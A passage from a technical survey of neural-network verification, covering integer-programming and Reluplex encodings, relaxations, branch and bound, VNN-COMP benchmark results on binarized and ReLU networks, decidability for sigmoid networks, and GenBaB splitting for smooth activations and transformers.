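M is a number larger than the absolute value of z can ever be. The inequalities require z ≥ 0 if s = 1 and z < 0 if s = 0. Solvers replace the strict inequality with a tiny margin. The solver then looks for an input and a value for every s that break the property.

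The small network's output is above 1 only when both neurons are at +1. This requires x ≥ 0 and 1 − x ≥ 0, so any x from 0 to 1 is a counterexample. The solver finds one from any starting point without using a gradient.

The number of possible sign combinations doubles with every neuron, so attacks search only some of them. One approach works backwards through the layers. It chooses signs for the last hidden layer that would produce a violation, then looks for signs in the preceding layer that would produce those, and continues until it reaches the input. If no permitted input can produce the chosen signs, it has to try others. If the solver covers every combination and finds no counterexample, the result is a proof, which the next section explains.

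### Binarized traffic-sign classifiers

VNN-COMP has a benchmark with these difficulties. It uses three binarized networks that Mădălina Eraşcu and Andreea Postovan of the West University of Timișoara trained to sort photographs of German road signs into 43 classes. The networks have between about 0.9 and 1.8 million parameters, nearly all binary. They take square colour images 30, 48 or 64 pixels wide, and classify between 81.5 and 96.5 percent of the German test images correctly.

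The benchmark checks local robustness for three random images per network, with ε set to 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15, presumably on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255. This makes 45 problems, each with a 480-second limit. Finite differences on the largest images would need about 2,050 network runs per second to complete 40 steps in that time. SobolBox could accept images of this size, but its developer did not enter it in the benchmark.

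Four of the seven tools in the 2023 competition produced results on these networks, according to *Benchmarking Local Robustness of High-Accuracy Binary Neural Networks* (2023). In 2025 only α,β-CROWN scored, and in 2026 three tools did:

| Year | Tool | Violations | Proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | α,β-CROWN | 43 | 0 |
| 2026 | α,β-CROWN | 36 | 0 |
| 2026 | Vibecheck | 22 | 0 |
| 2026 | PyRAT | 1 | 0 |

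Nine of the 45 problems use the smallest ε, which lets each brightness value change by at most 1. α,β-CROWN left only two problems unsolved in 2025, so it must have found violations in at least seven of those nine. Even changes this small were usually enough to change the predicted class. Counterexamples to these properties must therefore be fairly common, and finding many of them doesn't show that the tool would find rare ones in another binarized network.

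In the two competition reports, α,β-CROWN's developers describe how it computes bounds and splits problems, but not how it searches for counterexamples. The true gradient of these networks is zero, so a PGD search would need a surrogate slope. Branch and bound could also have found some of the violations. The results alone don't show which explanation is right, and they aren't evidence for any particular surrogate.

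The fall from 43 to 36 doesn't show that the tool got worse either, because the proposers' script can generate new problems from other images and the organisers changed how they check counterexamples in 2026. They now run each submitted input through a fixed version of ONNX Runtime on a CPU, and they don't penalise a counterexample that misses the output condition by up to 0.0001.

That allowance suits networks in which rounding errors stay small. In a Sign network, a pre-activation can be slightly above zero on the GPU that ran the search and slightly below zero on the CPU that checks the result. The neuron's output then changes by 2, and the final scores may change by far more than 0.0001. A search on a binarized network should therefore run each candidate in the software that will check it, and keep searching if the violation disappears.

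## Proving a property of a piecewise-linear network

An integer-programming solver proves that the property holds for a binarized network by ruling out every combination of signs. Complete verifiers for ReLU networks use the same idea. A ReLU neuron becomes linear once the sign of its pre-activation z is fixed. When the sign is fixed for every neuron, the whole network is linear, and linear programming can find its highest output exactly.

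### From signs to linear problems

Suppose we want to prove that the small network with ReLU, N(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(1 − x), satisfies N(x) ≤ 2.5 for x from −1 to 2. The method that needs the least computation is interval arithmetic, which passes ranges through the network instead of numbers. Both pre-activations lie between −1 and 2, so each neuron outputs between 0 and 2, and the sum is at most 4. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because it includes the case where both neurons output 2 at once, although the first does so only at x = 2 and the second only at x = −1.

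Going through the signs gives an exact answer:

| x | 1 − x | Inputs | N(x) | Highest output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | Positive | −1 to 0 | 1 − x | 2 |
| Positive | Positive | 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Positive | Negative | 1 to 2 | x | 2 |
| Negative | Negative | None | – | – |

The maximum is 2, so the property holds. In general, n neurons have at most 2ⁿ combinations of signs, and each gives a linear problem, so the procedure must end. But an ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons, so it has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

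Many neurons do not need to be split into cases. If x ranged only from 0.2 to 0.8, both pre-activations would stay positive and N would be a single linear function. Verifiers therefore first compute a lower bound l and an upper bound u for every pre-activation z. A neuron is stable if its bounds imply that z cannot change sign, and unstable if l < 0 < u. Only unstable neurons count towards the exponent, and good methods avoid splitting most of them.

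### Reluplex: repair first, split later

Katz and colleagues built Reluplex on the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programming. Simplex assigns every variable a value and repeatedly corrects values that are out of bounds, while keeping all the equations true. Reluplex represents each neuron with two variables, b for its pre-activation and f for its output, and temporarily allows f to differ from ReLU(b).

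Suppose the property is N(x) < 1.8, so a counterexample needs an output y of at least 1.8. The equations are b₁ = x, b₂ = 1 − x and y = f₁ + f₂. One possible run is:

| Step | x | b₁ | f₁ | b₂ | f₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfy the equations | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Raise y to 1.8 | 0 | 0 | 1.8 | 1 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Raise b₁ to match f₁ | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | −0.8 | 0 | 1.8 |

After the second step, neither neuron's output equals the ReLU of its pre-activation. Raising b₁ to 1.8 repairs the first neuron and moves x to 1.8. This lowers b₂ to −0.8, whose ReLU is 0, so the second neuron's output is now correct too. The input 1.8 is a counterexample, found without splitting any neuron into cases.

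A proof usually needs splits. If the property is N(x) ≤ 2.5, no repair can succeed, and Reluplex splits a neuron after repairing it five times. If it splits the first neuron, then for x ≤ 0 that neuron outputs 0 and the other at most 2, so y cannot reach 2.5. For x ≥ 0, the bounds still allow y to reach 2 + 1 = 3, so the second neuron needs a split too. The splits give the first three rows of the table of signs, and y stays below 2.5 in all three.

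Each split also tightens the bounds on other neurons and can make them stable. Katz and colleagues often found that after they split about 10 percent of the neurons, all the rest were stable. Reluplex also uses conflict analysis, a technique from logic solvers. When a contradiction follows from an early split, it undoes every later split at once.

The 41 successful proofs of the first ACAS Xu property needed about 1.5 million splits in total, with an average of 37,000 splits and 2.7 hours per network. The maximum depth of nested splits averaged 47, far below the 300 that a full enumeration could require.

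Katz and colleagues also compared Reluplex with general-purpose solvers on eight simpler queries, with a four-hour limit per query. Reluplex solved all eight. Gurobi solved three, and according to its logs, it was fast when it needed no splits and timed out whenever it did. Four satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers, which decide formulas that mix logic with arithmetic, solved at most two each. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) applies Reluplex to convolutional networks.

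### One binary variable per neuron

A mixed-integer encoding describes the whole network to a general-purpose optimizer. As in the encoding of Sign, each unstable neuron gets a variable s that is 0 or 1. Its output y then has to satisfy four inequalities:

- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z
- y ≤ us
- y ≤ z − l(1 − s)

If s = 1, the second and fourth inequalities give y = z, and the first then means z ≥ 0. If s = 0, the first and third give y = 0, and the second then means z ≤ 0. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) proves that these constraints are equivalent to ReLU. Stable neurons don't need a binary variable, so the number of binary variables equals the number of unstable neurons, as *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) points out.

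The optimizer first lets s take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into an ordinary linear program. If that program has no solution, neither does the original. Otherwise, the optimizer picks a fractional s, tries it at 0 and at 1, and repeats. The proof therefore depends on how much a fractional s permits. The two upper limits on y are equal when s = (z − l)/(u − l), and at that value they allow

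y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

This upper bound is the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u). Together with y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z, it encloses the graph of ReLU between z = l and z = u in a triangle whose third corner is (0, 0).

### The triangle relaxation

The size of the triangle depends on the bounds l and u. At z = 0, ReLU outputs 0, but the triangle allows outputs up to 0.67 when l = −1 and u = 2, and up to 50 when l = −100 and u = 100. A few loose bounds in an early layer can make the bounds in later layers too loose to prove the property.

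In the small network, the triangles bound the two neurons above by 2(x + 1)/3 and 2(2 − x)/3. These bounds add up to 2 for every x, so the relaxation gives the true maximum without a split. This works because N is convex and has a single input. A convex function on an interval reaches its maximum at an endpoint, and the upper lines touch ReLU at both endpoints.

Most networks are not convex, because they contain negative output weights. Consider

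H(x) = ReLU(x) − 2 · ReLU(x − 1), for x from −1 to 2

The network's output is 0 up to x = 0, rises to 1 at x = 1 and falls back to 0 at x = 2. At x = 1, the triangle relaxation allows the first neuron to output 4/3 while the second outputs 0, so it gives an upper bound of 4/3, although the true maximum is 1.

Convexity isn't enough when there are more inputs. For ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with both inputs between −1 and 1, the triangles give a bound of 3, but the true maximum is 2. Each pre-activation can reach 2, but not both at once, and a relaxation that treats each neuron separately doesn't account for this. A single constraint on both neurons, that their outputs sum to at most 2, would lower the bound to 2. In *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound*, Ferrari, Müller and colleagues (2022) add constraints on several neurons together and report that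 their verifier proved robustness for up to 28 percent more images than earlier verifiers on difficult networks.

Another improvement describes a single neuron more precisely by relating its output to its separate inputs instead of to their weighted sum (Anderson, Huchette and colleagues, 2018, *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks*). The full description needs exponentially many inequalities, but the solver can add only those that its current solution violates, and it can find one in linear time. On smaller problems, this made a leading solver seven times faster.

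### Branch and bound

Branch and bound combines a cheap relaxation with splitting. For a property that limits the output, it works like this:

1. Compute an upper bound on the output for the current problem.
2. If the bound is within the limit, discard the problem, because it contains no counterexample.
3. Otherwise, run the network on a promising input, such as the one where the bound is highest, and stop if it is a counterexample.
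4. If it is not, choose an unstable neuron, split the problem into its two signs and repeat for both halves.

Suppose the property is H(x) ≤ 1.2. The first bound, 1.33, is too high to prove it, so the verifier splits the first neuron. For x ≤ 0, both neurons are inactive and H is 0. For x ≥ 0, the first neuron outputs exactly x, and the bound falls to 1. Both values are below 1.2, so the verifier has proved the property without splitting the second neuron.

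If every neuron on a branch has a fixed sign, the remaining problem is linear and a linear solver can solve it. Ferrari and colleagues stress that branch and bound is therefore complete only for piecewise-linear activation functions.

Splitting the input region instead of a neuron works well only when the network has few inputs, because halving the range of one input among thousands barely changes the bound. Splitting some neurons also barely changes the bound, so verifiers estimate how much each possible split would improve it before choosing one.

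### Bounding on a GPU

Solving a linear program for each of thousands of problems takes too long, so the leading tools use a coarser relaxation. They keep the triangle's upper line but replace its two lower edges with a single line, y ≥ αz, where α can be any number from 0 to 1. The verifier works backwards from the output, replacing each neuron with its upper line if its coefficient is positive and with its lower line if it is negative. The result is one linear expression in the inputs, whose maximum over a box takes almost no computation to find.

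For H, this gives

H(x) ≤ 2(x + 1)/3 − 2α(x − 1)

The highest value over the interval is 2 when α = 0 and 4 when α = 1. At α = 1/3 the x terms cancel and the bound is 1.33, as tight as the full triangle. Tools search for a good α with gradient steps. Every α from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so stopping the search early makes the bound less precise but still sound.

A split on a hidden neuron adds a condition such as z ≥ 0, and the inputs that satisfy it rarely form a box. The verifier includes the condition in the bound with a multiplier, usually written β, and also improves this multiplier by gradient steps. These computations are mostly matrix multiplications, so a GPU can bound many subproblems at once.

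α,β-CROWN takes its name from methods that use these two parameters. Ladner and colleagues reproduce its developers' description, according to which it also adds cutting planes (extra inequalities that tighten the relaxation) and uses the mixed-integer encoding on smaller networks. Vibecheck likewise has a GPU-based branch-and-bound solver and optimizes the slopes of its ReLU relaxations. NeuralSAT combines bounding with clause learning, which records the combination of splits behind each contradiction so that the search does not try it again. In 2025, as Kaulen and colleagues record, the α,β-CROWN team added a method that uses the constraints to discard parts of a problem that cannot contain a counterexample. They said it cut running time by more than half on one type of control problem.

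### What a proof can cost

Katz and colleagues proved that deciding a property of a ReLU network is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network. Their proof turns a well-known hard problem, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which needs at least one of three true-or-false conditions to be true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU neuron can evaluate a clause:

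1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

The value for each clause equals 1 if any of its three conditions is true and 0 if none is. The network adds these values, and the sum equals the number of clauses only if the input satisfies the whole formula. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore quickly determine whether any 3-SAT formula can be satisfied.

The inputs must be 0 or 1, because otherwise setting every input to 0.5 would satisfy every clause. To exclude values in between, Katz and colleagues require ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) to lie between 0 and ε, for a small ε. As printed, this step fails because the expression is 0 at x = 0.5, which meets the requirement. The theorem still holds, because the proof can use ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) instead. This expression is 0 at both 0 and 1 and positive between them, so requiring it to be at most 0 allows only those two values. The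 competition's SAT ReLU benchmark adapts this construction.

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and verifiers have improved greatly on the networks people train in practice. α,β-CROWN solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems in the 2026 competition, with a limit of 116 seconds each. These problems include the first property for all 45 networks, and Reluplex had run out of time on four of those. Part of the improvement comes from faster hardware.

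Image classifiers remain difficult. For a new benchmark in 2026, Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained six classifiers with methods designed to make robustness provable, and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 images for each. With 1,000 seconds per image, 5 percent of the 60,000 runs timed out. The rate varied widely between networks, as two classifiers for CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255 show:

| Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Proved robust | Timed out |
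|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| Wider | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |

The verifier proved fewer images robust for the wider network, but it also timed out on more, and the difference in timeouts is larger than the difference in proofs. If most of the undecided images are robust, the wider network could be the more robust of the two.

How hard a property is to prove also depends on how the network computes its function. ReluSplitter, a program used to create another competition benchmark, rewrites a network so that it computes the same function with more unstable neurons. The same properties hold, but they become harder to prove.

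### Other functions made of straight pieces

Any activation function with finitely many straight pieces allows the same treatment, with one case per piece:

| Function | Cases | Output in each case |
|---|---|---|
| Leaky ReLU | 2 | z above zero, a small multiple of z below |
| Hard tanh | 3 | −1, then z, then 1 |
| Hard sigmoid | 3 | 0, then a sloping line, then 1 |
| Unit step | 2 | 0, then 1 |
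| Maximum of m values | m | Whichever value is largest |

The mixed-integer encoding of the maximum, used in max-pooling, has one binary variable per input value. Exactly one of these variables equals 1, and the output must equal the corresponding input. A two-by-two pooling window therefore has four cases, compared with two for a ReLU.

*Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation* (Antal, Masara and Ábrahám, 2023) extends a method that computes the set of all possible outputs to the other four functions. The method represents the input region as a star set, a form of polyhedron that is easy to pass through linear layers, and splits the set wherever a neuron changes from one linear piece to another. A faster version encloses each activation function in a relaxation, so it does not need to split the set.

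They tested both versions on eight ReLU networks that control a hovering drone, with two properties per network. With a limit of 48 hours per problem, the exact version proved nine properties, found three violations and ran out of time on the other four. The faster version took less than 90 seconds on every problem but proved none of the properties.

One test network was a sonar classifier with 60 hidden ReLU neurons and an output that passes through a hard sigmoid and a unit step. At the largest ε, 0.01, the exact version proved robustness in two of the four problems and refuted it in the other two, taking up to 206 seconds. The faster version proved one and left three undecided. For a thermostat controller with two hidden layers of ten neurons, the exact version found inputs between 22 and 23 degrees at which the heater stays on when it should switch off.

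These networks are tiny and have step functions only at the output. A user could remove such a step and write its threshold into the property, leaving a nearly ordinary ReLU problem. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about networks with hundreds of hidden step functions.

### Binarized and quantized networks

Sign has two cases, like unit step, and its zero slope doesn't hinder a method that never uses slopes. Suppose the property for the Sign version of the small network is N(x) ≥ 0. The tightest straight-sided region around each jump gives a lower bound of −1, which is too loose, but a single split on whether x is negative proves the property. If x is negative, the first neuron outputs −1, and the second neuron's pre-activation is above 1, so it outputs +1. If x is zero or positive, the first neuron outputs +1 and the second outputs at least −1.

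Binarized networks can also be encoded purely in logic. A neuron with five inputs of +1 or −1, five weights of +1 or −1 and no bias outputs +1 exactly when at least three inputs have the same sign as their weights. A SAT solver, which decides whether a formula of true-or-false variables can be satisfied, can handle this kind of counting rule without any arithmetic. The first layer of an image classifier still receives ordinary numbers, so it needs an SMT or integer-programming solver, or an encoding of each pixel in bits. *Lossless Compression of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) notes that researchers have used integer programming to attack binarized networks, and have used it with constraint programming to train them.

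Quantized networks have more cases per neuron. An integer variable q can represent rounding through the inequalities q − 0.5 ≤ z ≤ q + 0.5. With 8-bit quantization, q can take up to 256 values. A solver that halves the range at every split may need eight splits to fix one neuron, whereas a ReLU neuron needs one.

An exact encoding does not guarantee that a solver will finish. No tool proved a property of the competition's binarized traffic-sign networks in 2025 or 2026, but almost all of the 2025 properties were false and so could not be proved. The benchmark therefore provides almost no evidence of how large a binarized network a verifier can prove robust.

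### Why tools support fewer functions

Katz and colleagues speculated in 2017 that their method would extend to other piecewise linear layers, such as max-pooling. The extension is simple in theory, but each new function needs its own rule for computing bounds, a relaxation for every position of the interval, a way of splitting, and an encoding if the tool uses an integer-programming solver. ReLU has only one kind of unstable interval, but hard tanh has three, because the interval can contain the lower corner, the upper corner or both, and each case needs different lines in its relaxation. A tool that runs on GPUs also needs a fast version of each rule.

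Mistakes in these rules can make a verifier unsound. For a hard sigmoid whose interval contains only the lower corner, Antal and colleagues print the upper line u(z − l)/(u − l), which is the line for ReLU. A common version of hard sigmoid rises from 0 at z = −3 to 1 at z = 3. If l = −4 and u = 0, the printed line is 0 everywhere, but the function's output at z = 0 is 0.5. A verifier that used this line would exclude outputs that the network produces, and could "prove" a false property. Their program may well use the correct line, but the example shows that even a simple function needs careful testing when it is added to a verifier.

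## Proving a property of a network with smooth activation functions

A verifier can split a ReLU at zero into two straight pieces. However many times it splits a sigmoid, every piece is still curved, although the bounds keep tightening.

### Halving a sigmoid network

With sigmoid activations, the small network computes N(x) = σ(x) + σ(1 − x) for x from −1 to 2, where σ is the sigmoid function. Its true maximum is 1.245, at x = 0.5. Interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 1.762, because each pre-activation can reach 2 and σ(2) is 0.881.

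A verifier can halve the range of x and bound each half separately. These are the bounds for the piece that ends at x = 0.5, after each halving:

| Range of x | Highest pre-activations | Upper bound on N |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to 2 | 2 and 2 | 1.762 |
| −1 to 0.5 | 0.5 and 2 | 1.503 |
| −0.25 to 0.5 | 0.5 and 1.25 | 1.400 |
| 0.125 to 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.875 | 1.328 |
| 0.3125 to 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.6875 | 1.288 |

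This is enough to prove N(x) ≤ 1.3. If the verifier halves only the pieces whose bound is still above 1.3, it finishes with twelve pieces. To prove a limit of 1.25, the pieces next to x = 0.5 have to be sixteen times narrower, because 1.25 is closer to the maximum.

If the limit equals the maximum, the halving never ends, because a piece of width w that ends at 0.5 has the bound σ(0.5) + σ(0.5 + w), which is above the maximum for every positive w. Searching for a counterexample doesn't help either, because there is none.

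Such a tie can't occur in practice in this network, because the maximum, 2σ(0.5), is irrational and a property file can only contain rational numbers. Other networks have ties at rational numbers. For example, M(x) = σ(x) + σ(−x) outputs exactly 1 for every x, so the property M(x) ≤ 1 holds. But on a piece from a to a + w, the interval bound is σ(a + w) + σ(−a), which is always above 1, so halving the pieces never proves the property. A similar tie arises when a user asks whether two differently written networks compute exactly the same function.

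### Accepting a margin

A delta-complete method avoids the endless halving because it may give either answer when the output comes within δ of the limit. The slope of a sigmoid is never more than 0.25, so for the small network, the interval bound on a piece of width w exceeds the output at any input in the piece by at most w/4. With δ = 0.01, pieces no wider than 0.04 are narrow enough, and halving the range seven times gives 128 pieces of width 0.023.

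The verifier then compares each piece's bound with the limit c. If the bound is at most c, the piece contains no counterexample. If the bound is above c, every input in the piece has an output above c − 0.01, and the verifier can answer "delta-sat". Every piece falls into one of these two cases, so the verifier always finishes.

For M(x) ≤ 1 the answer is "delta-sat", even though the property holds. A user who gets this answer can check a slightly weaker property, such as M(x) ≤ 1.01, which the same 128 pieces are enough to prove. The method is practical here only because there is one input, since cutting each of n inputs into 128 parts gives 128ⁿ boxes.

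*Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2018) presents a delta-complete method for sigmoid networks of any depth, which turns the network into a process that unfolds over time. The sigmoid satisfies the differential equation σ′ = σ(1 − σ), so a quantity g that starts at 0.5 and changes at the rate z · g · (1 − g) equals σ(z) after one unit of time. Each layer of the network becomes one stage of the process. Tools for hybrid systems, which combine continuous change with sudden switches, can then analyse it. Reachability in such systems was already known to be delta-decidable for functions that a program can compute to any desired precision.

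Ivanov and colleagues translated the network mainly so that they could verify it together with the machine it controls, whose equations of motion have the same form as the translated network. They proved that one network always drives an underpowered car to the top of a hill, and that another steers a quadrotor to its goal without a collision. They compared running times with a mixed-integer method that approximates each sigmoid by straight pieces. The mixed-integer method was faster on small networks and on networks with few layers, but its running time grew exponentially with depth, while that of Ivanov's method grew linearly.

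### Whether an exact method can exist

Nobody knows whether an algorithm could exactly settle every property of every sigmoid network. The question is closely related to a problem in logic that has been open since the 1950s. Alfred Tarski proved that an algorithm can decide every statement about the real numbers that uses only addition, multiplication and comparison, but nobody knows whether an algorithm can still do this when the statements may also use the exponential function.

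*DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* proves that this problem is equivalent to verifying networks that may use ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and a less common function, NLReLU(z) = ln(ReLU(z) + 1). An algorithm for either problem would give an algorithm for the other. One direction is short. The equation y = σ(x) means the same as

(eˣ + 1) · y = eˣ

so any question about a sigmoid network is already a statement about real numbers and exponentials.

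The other direction has to express arbitrary statements of that kind as questions about networks, which can only add values, multiply them by constants and apply activation functions. The missing ingredient is the logarithm. For x ≥ 1, NLReLU(x − 1) is exactly ln x. For x between 0 and 1, the proof uses the identity

ln x = σ⁻¹(x) − 2 tanh⁻¹(x) + NLReLU(x)

A verification question can express the inverse functions by using a variable a with the condition σ(a) = x. A network can then multiply two variables using logarithms, because ln(ab) = ln a + ln b. The remaining steps use an earlier theorem by the logicians Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie, which reduces the problem to statements of a simpler form.

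The second direction depends on NLReLU, which few networks use, and the paper leaves a proof without NLReLU to future work. A positive answer to Tarski's question would therefore mean that an exact algorithm exists for ordinary sigmoid networks, but a negative answer would not rule one out.

Ivanov and colleagues had already proved the first direction for sigmoid networks with rational weights, and they combined it with Schanuel's conjecture. This unproven conjecture in number theory is, roughly, that exponentials satisfy no polynomial equations except those that follow from the rules for exponents. If it is true, Tarski's question has a positive answer, so properties of these networks are decidable. The reasoning is sound, but the result depends on the conjecture and gives no bound on running time. The conjecture matters because an algorithm that only narrows its bounds can't tell an exact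 tie from a very small difference, and the conjecture limits which ties can occur.

They also give a theorem for networks with one hidden layer that doesn't need the conjecture. Its assumptions, which they describe as mild, exclude almost every real network if read literally. One assumption is that eᵇ is rational for every bias b in the hidden layer, and the limits on the inputs, after division by a whole number, must meet the same condition. Computers store biases and limits as rational numbers, and eᵇ is irrational for every rational b except 0, so all the biases would have to be 0 and the input region would shrink to a single point.

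The theorem can be repaired if the biases and limits are rational, because all these exponentials are then powers of a single number, e^(1/D) for some whole number D. That number is not a root of any nonzero polynomial with integer coefficients, so an algorithm can find the sign of any such polynomial at e^(1/D) by computing its value precisely enough. Properties of sigmoid networks with one hidden layer are therefore decidable, at least when the input region is a box.

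### Tangents and chords

In practice, verifiers for smooth functions rely on pairs of straight lines around each curve and split when the lines are too far apart. Which lines are valid depends on how the curve bends:

- To the right of zero, the sigmoid bends downwards. A chord, which joins two points of the curve, lies below it, and any tangent lies above it.
- To the left of zero, the sigmoid bends upwards, so the chord lies above the curve and the tangents lie below it.
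- If the interval contains zero, the upper line can start at the curve's left end and touch the curve at a point to the right of zero. If that point would lie beyond the interval, the chord is the upper line. The lower line mirrors this construction.

These lines can be far better than interval bounds. In the small network both pre-activations run from −1 to 2, and the tangent at z = 0.5 is a valid upper line:

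σ(z) ≤ 0.622 + 0.235(z − 0.5)

When the verifier adds the lines for the two neurons, the terms in x cancel and the bound is 2σ(0.5), or 1.245. This is the exact maximum, so the verifier doesn't need to split. The bound is exact because both pre-activations equal 0.5 at the maximum, which is where the tangent touches the curve. In most networks, the neurons reach their tangent points at different inputs, so the bound is somewhat above the true maximum.

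The line is only just valid, because at z = −1 its value is 0.270 and the sigmoid's is 0.269. A slightly lower line would cross the curve and make the verifier unsound.

Straight-line bounds also cannot settle whether M(x) ≤ 1. On any piece, the two upper lines add up to a line that is at least 1. That sum could equal 1 everywhere only if each upper line coincided with its curve.

Splitting improves these bounds quickly. On a short interval of width w, the vertical gap between the chord and the parallel tangent is about c · w²/8, where c is the curve's second derivative. Halving the interval divides this gap by four but only halves the error of interval arithmetic. The largest value of c is about 0.1 for sigmoid, 0.8 for tanh and GELU, and 1 for sine. Sine can therefore leave a gap ten times as large as sigmoid does on intervals of the same width, though interval widths depend on the network's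 weights.

Sine is more complicated because a wide interval can contain several peaks. Shi and colleagues use the chord as a bound if it lies entirely on one side of the curve. Otherwise, if the interval contains at most one inflection point and no peak or trough, they treat sine like a sigmoid. For wider intervals, they shift the endpoint back into a standard cycle and use binary search to find a line that meets the curve at that endpoint and is tangent to it elsewhere.

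### Choosing where to split

For ReLU, zero is the only sensible place to split. A smooth function has no corner, so a verifier has to choose the point as well as the neuron. GenBaB, the method of Shi and colleagues, chooses the point that makes the new lines fit best. For an interval from l to u and a split at p, it measures

tightness loss = area between the lines from l to p + area between the lines from p to u

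and picks the p with the smallest loss.

The middle of an interval can be a poor place to split, as ReLU shows. If the interval from −1 to 9 is split at its middle, z = 4, the left half still contains ReLU's corner at 0. The lines y = 0.8(z + 1) and y = z bound ReLU on that half, and the area between them is 2.5. Splitting at 0 instead reduces this area to zero. GELU is close to ReLU away from zero, so its best split on the same interval is also much nearer to 0 than to 4.

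Finding the best point takes too long to repeat at every split, so GenBaB computes it in advance for a grid of intervals and stores the results in a lookup table. During verification it uses the entry for the closest interval, or the interval's midpoint if the table has no usable entry. Every point inside the interval gives a valid split, so a coarse table can make the proof slower but never unsound. Building the table took from 49 seconds for a sigmoid network to about 12 minutes for vision transformers and for LSTMs, a type of recurrent network. Each network needs only one table, which is reused for every property.

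One value can also feed several nonlinear functions, as when a number in an LSTM enters both a tanh and a product. Splitting the value's interval tightens the lines for each function, so GenBaB adds up the losses of all of these functions.

To choose the neuron, GenBaB gives each candidate a score:

1. During the first attempt at a proof, it stores two linear expressions in the network's inputs for each neuron, one above the neuron's value and one below.
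2. For a candidate split, it recomputes the lines only for the functions that the neuron feeds. This gives a new bound on the output that depends on the neuron's value.
3. It replaces that value with the stored expressions, which takes the bound straight to the inputs and skips all the layers between.
4. It works out the resulting bound over the input region and uses it as the neuron's score.

BaBSR, an older rule for ReLU networks, stops at the preceding layer and leaves out the linear terms that remain there. The shortcut in GenBaB approximates those terms instead.

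### How many more proofs splitting gives

Shi and colleagues tested GenBaB on image classifiers that they trained on CIFAR-10 with PGD-altered images. The property was local robustness with ε = 1/255, and each problem had a limit of 300 seconds. They removed every image for which a simple bound already gave a proof, and every image for which PGD found a counterexample. They then kept up to 100 of the remaining images for each network. In the table, "4×100" means four layers with 100 neurons each:

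| Network | No splitting | Basic splitting | With the new neuron choice | Full GenBaB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid 4×100 | 28 | 34 | 57 | 58 |
| Sigmoid 4×500 | 16 | 19 | 24 | 24 |
| Tanh 4×100 | 25 | 34 | 48 | 49 |
| Tanh 6×100 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Sine 4×100 | 4 | 9 | 56 | 60 |
| Sine 4×500 | 4 | 7 | 21 | 22 |
| GELU 4×100 | 44 | 64 | 74 | 82 |
| GELU 4×500 | 27 | 39 | 36 | 39 |

Basic splitting chooses the neuron with a version of BaBSR and always splits in the middle. On the smaller sine network, it raises the number of proofs only from 4 to 9, while the new rule for choosing neurons raises it to 56. The choice of split point matters most for GELU, as the ReLU example would suggest. On the largest GELU network, the new rule did slightly worse than the BaBSR version until Shi and colleagues added the better split points.

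The gains shrink as networks grow. GenBaB proved 60 of the 100 problems for the sine network with 100 neurons per layer, but only 22 for the one with 500. Both networks are tiny compared with current image classifiers. Neither PGD nor GenBaB could settle the remaining problems. Because the selection removed both the easiest proofs and the known violations, these figures don't measure the share of all images that a verifier could prove robust.

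### Products and softmax

Verifying a transformer requires more than bounds on functions of one variable. An attention layer scores every part of its input against every other part by multiplying two computed vectors. It turns the scores into shares with softmax, then uses the shares to weight a third set of computed values. In both multiplications, both factors depend on the input.

A verifier encloses a product xy between two planes instead of two lines. Let x run from x₁ to x₂ and y from y₁ to y₂. Neither x − x₁ nor y − y₁ can be negative, so their product can't be either, and multiplying it out gives a lower plane:

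xy ≥ y₁x + x₁y − x₁y₁

The same argument at the other corners gives a second lower plane and two upper ones. If x and y both range from 0 to 2, their product at the centre is 1, but the planes only bound it between 0 and 2. Splitting the range of x at 1 halves the gap between the bounds at the centre of each new piece. Any weighted average of two valid lower planes is also valid, so α,β-CROWN can use such an average and adjust its weights by gradient steps, as it adjusts the slope of the lower line for ReLU.

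Softmax combines exponentials, a sum and a division. A verifier that bounds these one at a time loses the connection between them. Suppose there are two scores, each between 0 and 1. Their exponentials lie between 1 and 2.718 and the sum lies between 2 and 5.437, so interval arithmetic puts the first share between 0.18 and 1.36. A share can't exceed 1. If the verifier instead writes the share as

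1 / (1 + e^(s₂ − s₁))

the same arithmetic gives 0.27 to 0.73, which is the exact range. The way an exported file writes an operation can therefore decide whether a proof succeeds, even though both versions compute the same function.

### Results on transformers

Shi and colleagues also trained four small vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and selected problems in the same way, again with ε = 1/255. Fewer than 100 problems were left for each network. DeepT, an earlier verifier designed for transformers, does not split:

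| Layers, heads | Problems left | DeepT | α,β-CROWN, no splitting | Splitting ReLU only | Full GenBaB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3 | 67 | 0 | 1 | 47 | 49 |
| 1, 6 | 92 | 1 | 3 | 70 | 72 |
| 2, 3 | 72 | 0 | 11 | 63 | 65 |
| 2, 6 | 69 | 1 | 7 | 55 | 56 |

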